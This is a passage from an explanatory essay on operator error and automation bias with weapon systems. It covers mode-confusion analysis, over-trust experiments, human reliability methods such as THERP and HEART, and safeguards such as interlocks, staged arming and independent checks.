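The engineer describes the machine as a set of states and a list of events that move it from one state to another, and describes the operator's belief about the machine in the same way. A program then runs both from a common starting point, tries every possible event on each pair of machine state and belief it reaches, and looks for pairs in which the two disagree. If *f* gives the machine's next state and *g* gives the operator's next belief, an event *e* takes the pair (*s*, *b*) to (*f*(*s*, *e*), *g*(*b*, *e*)). The program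 stops when no new pairs appear.

Suppose a drone boat has four states: locked, neutral, manual and autonomous. Its operator has a console with five buttons, which keeps its own record of the boat's state and updates it only when someone presses one of them. A colleague on the dock can also release the lock by remote message, but the console's display does not change when this happens. A similar release happened by accident in Channel Islands Harbor. The rest of the design is invented.

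| Event | What the boat does | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote release message | Locked → neutral | No change |
| "Release" button | Locked → neutral | Locked → neutral |
| "Lock" button | Neutral → locked | Neutral → locked |
| "Manual" button | Neutral → manual | Neutral → manual |
| "Start" button | Neutral → autonomous | Neutral → autonomous |
| "Stop" button | Manual or autonomous → neutral | Manual or autonomous → neutral |

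In any state that the table doesn't mention, an event has no effect.

The search begins with the boat locked and the operator believing it is locked. The remote message puts the boat in neutral, but the operator still believes it is locked. The boat hasn't moved, so nobody has a reason to notice the change. The operator then presses "start", perhaps to check that the lock works. The boat becomes autonomous and drives off, while the console still shows "locked".

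The operator may well press "lock" next, which does nothing because the boat accepts a lock only in neutral. "Stop" would work, but an operator who suspects a mechanical fault may not try it first. If the operator instead presses "release" and then "manual", the console will show manual control while the boat continues its own mission.

The boat and the operator each have four states, which makes 16 pairs. The search reaches 11 of them, and in seven of those the operator's state doesn't match the boat's. The program tries every sequence, including ones an engineer might not have thought of.

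The fix is to make the console display the state that the boat reports. The remote message then also changes the operator's belief from locked to neutral, so the two columns of the table become identical. A new search reaches only four pairs, and the operator's belief matches the boat's state in all of them. However, if the console showed "stationary" for both locked and neutral, the display would never be false, but the operator couldn't tell whether pressing "start" would do nothing or send the boat off.

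Real machines have many states that an operator doesn't need to tell apart. Degani and Heymann therefore ask the engineer to decide first which differences matter for the task, and the search ignores the rest. The drone boat's operator has to know whether the lock is on, but probably doesn't need to know which of two pumps is cooling the engine.

Rushby tried his version on a surprise that had already happened in a simulator. An airliner's autopilot had automatically changed mode and begun to level off at the altitude the crew had selected. The captain then adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed past that altitude. Rushby's search found this sequence automatically. The demonstration is useful, but he knew what he was looking for, so it doesn't show how many unknown surprises the method would find in a new design.

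### Where the method stops

Whether a design passes the check depends on what the engineer assumes about the operator. The repaired drone boat passes only if its report arrives immediately and the operator reads it. If the report takes two seconds, the operator can press "start" before it arrives, and the old disagreement returns until the display updates. The model includes this delay only if the engineer thinks to add it.

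The McCain is a harder test because its screens did show which station was steering. A model that assumed the sailor knew everything on the screen would have found no disagreement there. To find one, the engineer would have to assume that a busy sailor may miss small green text. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes a replica of the console, built from manuals and photographs, on which it is easy to miss both which station is in control and whether the shafts are linked. Watching sailors use such a replica would have helped an engineer choose the right assumption. A designer needs both the formal search and the trial with people because they are good at finding different problems.

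The number of combinations to search is another limit. A machine with 20 independent on-off settings has about a million states, and pairing each one with every state the operator might believe the machine is in gives about a trillion combinations. Search programs can often handle this many by grouping similar states, but they still require a finite description of what the machine does.

A learned target recogniser, a program trained on example images to pick out targets, has no such short description. Its output may be simple, such as "target" or "not a target", and an engineer can let the search try either output at any moment. The search can then show whether the operator would know that the weapon had begun an attack, but not which objects will trigger one, because that depends on the image and there are far too many possible images to list.

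An operator can learn that a boat has four modes, but can only guess how a recogniser will do on some vehicles after seeing it succeed on others. If it has picked out 50 tanks in open desert, the operator may expect it to pick out tanks under trees, as a person could. The operator is then surprised when it marks a farm vehicle instead, even though no mode has changed and no display was out of date.

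Research on language models suggests how badly such guesses can go wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing a model answer one question, changed their expectations about another. They found that when the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers led them to trust it on questions it got wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. People's estimates improved when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence.

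Those experiments used written questions, and a target recogniser may mislead people in other ways. But a weapon's developer could run a similar test by showing operators some of the recogniser's results and asking them to predict what it will do with new images. The images that most operators get wrong would be a good starting point for training operators or deciding where not to use the weapon.

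## How over-trust keeps operators from catching errors

An operator who knows which images fool a target recogniser still has to be paying attention when one appears. After watching the recogniser label several hundred vehicles correctly, he may stop comparing its labels with the video, or he may notice that a label and the video disagree and believe the label anyway.

### Complacency and automation bias

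Over-trust, or relying too much on a machine, takes two main forms. The first is complacency, a lapse of attention in which the operator checks the machine too rarely. The second is automation bias, an error of judgement in which the operator acts on the machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. An operator who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. An operator who fails to act because the machine raised no alarm makes an error of omission. For instance, a soldier might let an armed man walk up to the fence because the sentry gun hasn't marked him.

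An operator can miss a fault without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, pointed out in 2000 that an operator watching six displays would be foolish to stare at the one that almost never fails. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a rare fault. The more convincing experiments therefore record how much evidence people looked at, or compare them with people who did the same job without the machine.

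### Why reliable machines get poor supervision

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also have to watch the machine, although even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens on it. Meanwhile, their own skills fade without practice, even though they need more skill than before because something has usually gone wrong when they have to take over. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

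In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco describe the same change in air defence, where operators who used to fight one target at a time now supervise a system that fights many. They expect operators to lose skills and situational awareness, which is the ability to notice what is there, understand it and anticipate what it will do next. Patriot had been in service for about 20 years by then, but they write that nobody had a good understanding of what the supervisor's job consists of or how to prepare trainees for it.

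In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the effect of steady automation. Their 24 participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges for faults. The program caught a constant share of faults for some participants, either 88% or 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others. Participants noticed about 33% of the faults the steady program missed, compared with about 82% for the varying one. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught most of the missed faults even when the program was steady. Steady automation seems to do most harm when operators have other work, as they nearly always do on a warship or in a missile battery.

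Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied errors of both omission and commission in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students fly a simulated mission, half of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the computer failed to prompt, and the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time.

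Despite these results, automation can still be worth using, since the machine is right most of the time. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that with more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. A display that shows the operator which vehicle to attack is therefore riskier than one that only highlights three vehicles and shows their speeds.

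Mary Cummings, whom Sparrow followed on over-trust, warned in 2004 that people tend not to look for evidence against a solution once a computer has offered it. She had worked on decision aids for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, where an operator has little time to choose a missile for a new target.

### Wrong advice about whom to shoot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot adviser agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right.

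When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answers in 58% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 students, and in 67% of cases in the second, with 423 American adults online. The students' accuracy fell from 72% on their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Whether the students' robot was in the room or projected on a screen made no difference, and a plain box that gave its answer as text was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

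Some of this deference was reasonable given what the participants believed. Suppose a person's first answer is right with probability *p*, the robot's is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. After a disagreement, the chance that the person was right is *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)], which is less than half whenever *q* is larger than *p*. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so given that belief they should have switched. Their mistake was rating the robot so highly when it had shown them no results and had told them it could be wrong. A crew that receives a new recogniser with a good reputation but no track record is in a similar position.

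*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a task closer to real identification and surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst that could be right or wrong. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI. People who knew least leaned slightly towards rejecting the advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. However, the sample included few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

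Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

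The paper suggests that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against the civilians' 52%, though the estimate adjusts for this. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians and well after chatbots had become familiar. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because nobody had to notice something the adviser had left out.

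### Wrong answers from an assistant

Newer AI systems explain themselves in fluent sentences, which could make people more likely to accept their errors. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give that answer confidently on some of the puzzles.

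In the first of three experiments, with 359 participants, people who had a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it. People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

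Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": people adopt the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Their second experiment added a 30-second time limit, which is closer to the conditions of an air-defence crew. The limit lowered accuracy generally, but didn't reliably make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Across all three experiments, though, people under time pressure rejected the machine's wrong answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit.

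An operator can sometimes avoid a bad decision by not making one, for instance by leaving a radar track marked "unknown". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that AI advice makes this less likely. Participants who received mostly wrong advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often incorrect, and they felt surer of them. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have displaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses.

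### What Patriot and Aegis can show

The CSET brief compares two American air-defence systems to argue that an organisation can build over-trust into its routines. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have nearly the same modes, including one in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. But Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, several qualified sailors helped identify each track, and they could do so by hand even in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working.

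The comparison between Patriot and Aegis is a weak test of whether organisation matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares a few disasters and gives no error rates, so it can't show which service's crews err less often. The systems also differ in ways that have little to do with doctrine. Patriot crews were often shooting at ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond, and the battery that hit the Tornado had poor communications, whereas an Aegis crew has many people working in the same room.

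The Navy's approach has failed too, as the brief acknowledges in the case of the Vincennes. A month after the brief appeared, a failed IFF misled the crew of the Gettysburg. The 1991 manual had warned about this sort of fault, but it also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Distrusting the equipment doesn't protect a friendly aircraft if the crew is supposed to fire when in doubt.

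Patriot's history is better evidence, because the Army first told units not to use the automatic mode and later made it the default. The equipment also changed in between, but the reversal shows that an organisation can decide how far its crews rely on a machine. Such a decision cannot prevent every error, since the Tornado was shot down even though an operator had to approve firing. To measure how many errors the Navy's practice prevents, researchers would have to train crews under both sets of rules and test them on the same console with the same tracks.

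### Rejecting good advice

An operator who trusts the machine too little can also cause a disaster by vetoing a correct engagement or ignoring a true warning. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. Repeated false alarms can also reduce trust, as they did for the captain of the McCain.

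Kahn and colleagues put the Vincennes in this category, saying the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The CSET brief, which shares its lead author, says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. That fits the Navy's investigation better, since the large screens didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing. Teaching a crew to trust the system more won't help if they never saw the information.

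The figures from the West Point experiment probably greatly overstate how often people rejected good AI advice. They put rejected good advice at 44% of the cadets' trials with AI advice and 45% of the civilians', far above accepted bad advice. However, the paper counts advice as followed only when somebody changed their answer, and it seems to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice, even those in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 such trials, and the paper counts 516.

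In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants were suspicious of the AI. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said that they had followed the robot blindly. This is consistent with Holbrook's experiments, because people can doubt a machine's moral advice and still accept its report that a building contains enemies, and they may also defer more than they admit.

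Whether an operator's review improves accuracy depends on both over-trust and under-trust. Suppose the operator can only approve or reject what the machine proposes, and the machine is right with probability *r*. If the operator rejects a share *b* of its bad proposals and a share *g* of its good ones, review improves accuracy only when (1 − *r*)*b* is larger than *rg*, that is, when *r* is below *b*/(*b* + *g*). In the third Wharton experiment, the control group rejected 20.0% of the bad answers they consulted and 12.4% of the good ones. Reviewers with these rejection rates would improve accuracy only if the machine were right less than 62% of the time.

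This assumes that both errors are equally bad. If approving a bad attack is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the same reviewers are worth having until the machine is right about 94% of the time. These numbers come from puzzles and shouldn't be applied to any real weapon, but the same calculation applies to every weapon that needs an operator's approval to attack. As the machine improves, the operator has to catch a larger share of its bad proposals and reject a smaller share of its good ones for the review to be worth having.

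### What reduces over-trust

Some evidence suggests that letting people experience automation failures in training reduces complacency. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the computer fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its diagnoses than those who had only heard that it could fail, but they still didn't check all of it.

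Rewards and feedback had a larger measured effect, at least on puzzles. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them at once whether they were right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and rejected slightly fewer of its good ones. In the calculation above, this raises the point at which review stops being useful from 62% to 84%. Part of the gain came from trying harder, because accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot also rose, from 42% to 64%. With wrong advice, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, so a bad answer still lowered it at least as much as it did without the rewards and feedback. A trainer can give instant feedback in a simulator, but a crew in combat may learn the truth hours later or, like the Patriot crew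 that hit the F/A-18, never be certain of it.

Some designers want the machine to display how confident it is. Cadets responded to this kind of information. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. But the label was unrelated to accuracy in that experiment, so the cadets were trusting an unsupported claim. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Feedback only partly reduced the effect. Displaying confidence is therefore useful if the developer has checked that nine in ten objects labelled "90%" are targets, and harmful otherwise.

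Another idea is to make operators commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this and similar designs in 2021 with 199 people planning healthy meals. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. The evidence for targeting is less encouraging. Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer first, and most still changed it when the robot's was different. The students who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of about 66%, against 49% for those who changed it. An independent judgement seems to need good independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a longer look, which the crew facing the Tornado lacked.

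Removing the machine may not immediately restore the operator's judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after it was removed, and in one experiment the errors did not decrease over later trials. An armed force that plans to fall back on manual operation when it doubts a recogniser should test that fallback with people who have spent months using the recogniser.

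### From students to combat crews

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and no lives were at stake, but professionals also over-trust automation. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator where the automation failed without warning. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures. When a false message reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, nearly all of them shut down the engine, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

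The cadets did better than civilians, but they were in a classroom course, not under fire. Real crews have stronger reasons to be careful than someone earning course credit. They also have less time, get orders from above and may have learned to trust the system, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had. It's hard to say which of these matters more, so laboratory percentages are a poor guide to how a particular crew will perform.

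Over-trust is probably worse in the field than in these experiments, because participants had plenty of chances to become suspicious. Holbrook's robot disagreed at random, and the Wharton chatbot was wrong about half the time. A recogniser that armed forces are willing to buy will be right far more often, and a crew might go through a whole deployment without seeing it fail. Earlier research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of over-trust when automation is consistently accurate.

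## Barriers that keep an operator's error from causing harm

A crew that has never seen its recogniser fail will probably miss the first failure, and even a watchful crew sometimes types a wrong number. A designer can put a barrier between the operator's action and the attack so that some of these errors do no harm. But barriers take time and sometimes stop attacks that should go ahead, so the designer has to decide which errors to guard against.

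### Which errors deserve a barrier

American weapon programmes make this decision with the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

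Under the standard, a hazard that could kill is never low risk. The risk is serious if the hazard is unlikely but possible during the weapon's life, and medium if it is improbable. Only eliminating the hazard lowers the risk further, and a programme can't claim to have done this through training or warnings. By contrast, a hazard that could cost at most a few thousand dollars is low risk even if it is likely to occur once in the weapon's life. A strike order therefore deserves a safeguard against wrong coordinates, however rarely operators enter them, though a fuel report may not.

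The standard requires the programme to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, but doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard. An official then has to accept the risk that remains.

### How often operators err

To rate an error's probability, an engineer needs to know how often people make it. The best-known method for estimating this is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the US nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst breaks a job into steps and draws a tree in which each step succeeds or fails. The analyst then takes a basic probability for each failure from the handbook, adjusts it for conditions such as stress and for the effect of earlier failures, and allows for the chance that somebody corrects the error. The 1983 final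 edition gives a chance of about 3 in 1,000 that a person picks the wrong control from a group of similar ones distinguished only by labels, and about 1 in 10 that a person checking routine work against a written list misses an error.

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes and updates a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst chooses one of nine types of task, each with a basic error probability, and multiplies that probability by a factor for each of 38 error-producing conditions that applies. Unfamiliarity with the task multiplies the probability by up to 17, time pressure by up to 11 and boredom by up to 1.4. If a condition with maximum multiplier *m* applies only in proportion *p*, the factor is (*m* − 1)*p* + 1.

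The estimated error probability depends heavily on the analyst's choice of *p*. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, gives 0.16 as HEART's average error probability for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. Judging a target from a video might count as such a task. If the analyst judges time pressure to be at a tenth of its full strength, the factor is 2 and the error probability is 0.32. At half strength, the factor is 6 and the probability is 0.96. Two reasonable analysts could easily disagree by this much about a crew in combat.

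The data behind these numbers are thin. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and found only 180 that met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, in some cases because they had found no new evidence against them. Williams invented the method and his company helped pay for the review, so he was not neutral. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), Bell and Swain admit that most of the estimates in the THERP handbook are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty ranges are matters of judgement.

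The numbers are even less reliable for a new weapon. THERP's values are for staff with at least six months in the job, working in a reasonably comfortable control room with no emergency. They mostly cover errors in following instructions, and Bell and Swain say there is little information on errors of interpretation, such as taking a farmer for an infiltrator. Analysts only occasionally consider actions that no procedure called for, such as the release of the drone boat's lock. They also leave out sabotage, although an enemy will try to make a weapon's operators err.

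The Department of Defense accepts that nobody can derive the failure probability of a software function from historical data, so its standard classifies software by how much control it has. Software falls in the strictest category if it controls dangerous hardware and nobody could intervene in time. If a failure of such software could kill, the programme must analyse everything down to the code and test it in depth. Leaving time for a separate safety mechanism to intervene doesn't relax this requirement. The programme can skip the code analysis only if someone else must complete the software's commands and there are several independent protections.

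Engineers can use error rates to compare two consoles, but not to predict how many wrong targets an army will hit. For a new weapon, the severity of the worst possible result is a better guide to where barriers should go.

### Which barriers to prefer

The standard lists five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness. The first is to choose a design without the hazard. If that isn't feasible, the engineer should change the design to make harm less likely or less severe, then add engineered safety devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. A programme should avoid relying on these alone for hazards that could kill.

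Suppose a drone could attack the wrong house because its operator mistyped a coordinate. Using a drone that carries only a camera removes the hazard, and using a smaller warhead reduces the harm. A lock that keeps the warhead from arming outside an approved area is an engineered device, and a message such as "this point is in a town" is a warning. Telling operators to type carefully is training, and a rule that a colleague must check the coordinate is, in effect, training too.

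This ranking makes sense because the measures near the top keep working when people are tired or convinced that they are right. However, the standard gives no data to support it, and there must be exceptions. A lock that crews routinely tape open is probably worth less than a good drill.

### Locks and staged arming

An interlock is a device or piece of software that blocks an action until a fixed condition is met, such as a pin being removed. Checking such a condition takes much less judgement than a machine would need to refuse an order. The interlock should be independent of the channel that carries the command, so that one slip or software fault can't both send the command and release the interlock. The physical button that the Navy's programme added to its drone boats is independent in this way, because a mistaken message can't press it.

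The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked this independence. In 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed and corrected the slip within seconds, but the software did not fully register the correction, and the machine gave the patient a massive overdose. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that the older Therac-20 had a similar software fault. Separate hardware interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone, but the manufacturer relied on software in place of those interlocks in the Therac-25.

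In staged arming, the weapon becomes dangerous in steps, each with its own condition. The fuze of an artillery shell, for instance, may need both the acceleration of firing and the spin of flight before it arms, so dropping the shell does not arm it. An autonomous drone could likewise stay unarmed until it has flown a set distance from its launcher, entered the approved area and received a final release from the operator.

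Staged arming can fail when one event satisfies several conditions at once. When a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the break-up set off most of the arming sequence of one of its hydrogen bombs, much as a deliberate release would have. A single switch in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion, according to a later review by Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories. An operator's error can also satisfy several conditions at once. If a drone's software uses the target's coordinates to work out the area where the drone is allowed to arm, a mistyped coordinate moves that area too, and the drone will arm over the wrong village. At least one condition should depend on information the operator didn't enter.

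### Limits and default values

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do if it went wrong, before a person could correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the time until correction. In the worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and so do other weapons of the same type. Limits on area, time, type of target and number of attacks reduce the damage even if nobody notices the error.

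Small changes in a limit can greatly affect the risk of error. A circle with a radius of five kilometres has 25 times the area of one with a radius of one kilometre. If vehicles that resemble the target are spread evenly, the weapon has about 25 times as many opportunities to pick a wrong one. A longer time limit also adds opportunities for error where traffic keeps bringing new vehicles into the area.

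These limits are weak mainly because an operator usually sets them. A busy operator may draw the area larger than necessary to avoid redrawing it, or enter the end of the mission in the wrong time zone. A second, outer limit that a headquarters sets and the operator can't widen would contain many of these errors. Even a correctly drawn area fails if the weapon's position data is wrong, as the Royal Majesty's was for more than a day. A limit on target type also fails if the recogniser misidentifies the target.

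Default values, which the system uses when an operator enters nothing, can also keep an error from causing harm. The GPS receiver in Afghanistan had a dangerous default because it used its own position. A safer default would be for a weapon that restarts after a power failure to hold fire until someone chooses a mode. But no default is safe for everyone. A ship's gun that restarts in "hold fire" protects a passing airliner but leaves the crew exposed to a missile.

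### A second person

Armed forces often ask a second person to check an important entry. Suppose an operator enters a wrong coordinate on 1 in 100 missions and a checker misses 1 in 100 wrong coordinates. If the two errors are independent, the chance that a wrong coordinate gets through on a given mission is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

The operator's and checker's errors usually aren't independent. The checker may be looking at the same screen, have heard the same briefing and know that the operator is good at the job. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence. In the table, *N* is the checker's chance of missing an error when the two people work independently, set here at 1 in 100.

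| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses | Value when *N* is 1 in 100 | Wrong coordinates that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 missions |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% | About 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | About 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

An army that flies 10,000 such missions a year would expect one wrong coordinate to get through if the checks were independent, and about 50 if they were highly dependent on each other.

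Under high dependence, a better checker makes almost no difference. If *N* falls to 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 200 missions still goes ahead with a wrong coordinate. Adding a third person who depends on the second to the same degree only lowers this to about 1 in 390. Making the checker independent helps much more. For instance, both people can type the coordinate from the original target request without seeing each other's entry, while software compares the two. This will still miss an error in the request itself.

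*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the weights in THERP's dependence formulas never had a documented basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years although the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park estimated dependence using data from students who ran a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of tasks, it ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 50% for THERP's "high" level.

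These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. Each rests on one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed both tasks, and a pair of tasks that no student failed together would not have appeared among the examples. Each student also did both tasks, so the data don't directly measure how well one person checks another. Dependence was lower when the two tasks used different parts of the display. That finding may carry over to checking, and it suggests giving the checker a separate screen.

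The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has published a newer model for analysing how a first failure changes the situation for the next action. It suits a weapon crew well because a checker who hears the operator call out "incoming missile" looks at the track already expecting to see one.

Some analysts set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors, often around one in a million. According to Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), this minimum may originally have been meant to prompt analysts to look for dependence they had overlooked, though many have treated it as an absolute limit. Looking for overlooked dependence is sensible. If four checks each missed 1 error in 100 and were independent, together they would miss 1 in 100 million, and a designer who claims a figure like that has probably overlooked something the checkers share.

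A second person can catch an operator's error only if that person is present. In July 2016 a petty officer on a Taiwanese patrol ship launched a supersonic anti-ship missile during a drill, with the system in combat mode instead of training mode. The missile hit a fishing boat and killed its captain. Taiwan's navy said the petty officer had been working without the supervision its procedures required.

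Adding more people than a task needs may cause errors. Bell and Williams raised HEART's multiplier for extra people from 1.03 to 1.2, partly because learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often when another learner was in the car. One study of driving tests is poor evidence about missile crews, but it is a reason to give the checker a real task rather than just have them present.

### Confirmation prompts and delays

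A confirmation prompt requires the operator to repeat or approve a command before the system carries it out. It can catch a slip, especially if the second action differs from the first, because an operator who pressed the wrong button by accident is unlikely to make another wrong movement straight afterwards. The main problem is habituation, in which people who see the same prompt every day learn to answer it without reading it.

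The best evidence on how people respond to repeated warnings comes from computer security. In a 2018 experiment by Anthony Vance and colleagues, people installing mobile apps over three weeks heeded security warnings less as time went on, but the decline was slower when the warning changed its appearance each time. In a much larger field study in 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate. That figure overstates carelessness, because many of those warnings were false alarms that were harmless to ignore. A prompt that appears before every attack has the same weakness, because the right answer is nearly always yes.

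Confirmation prompts are even less effective against mistakes. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. When the software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", he clicked yes. According to federal investigators, he said he had misunderstood a drill and believed the attack was real. If so, he intended to send the alert, and the prompt did not expose his error. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no cancellation message ready. It later required two people to send an alert.

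A designer can make a prompt more useful by saving it for unusual commands and asking for an answer that takes thought. Having to type the name of the town nearest the target might stop an operator who has the wrong coordinate, but it won't stop one who has the right coordinate for the wrong building.

The system can also hold the command for a few seconds so that the operator can cancel it. People often notice slips almost at once, as the Therac-25 operator did, but someone who has misjudged a target will usually wait for the delay to end. A ten-second delay makes almost no difference before an attack on a bridge, but it matters more against an incoming missile. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers about 340 metres a second, so a crew that detects one 20 kilometres away has just under a minute to respond, and the delay would use up about a sixth of that time.

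### After launch

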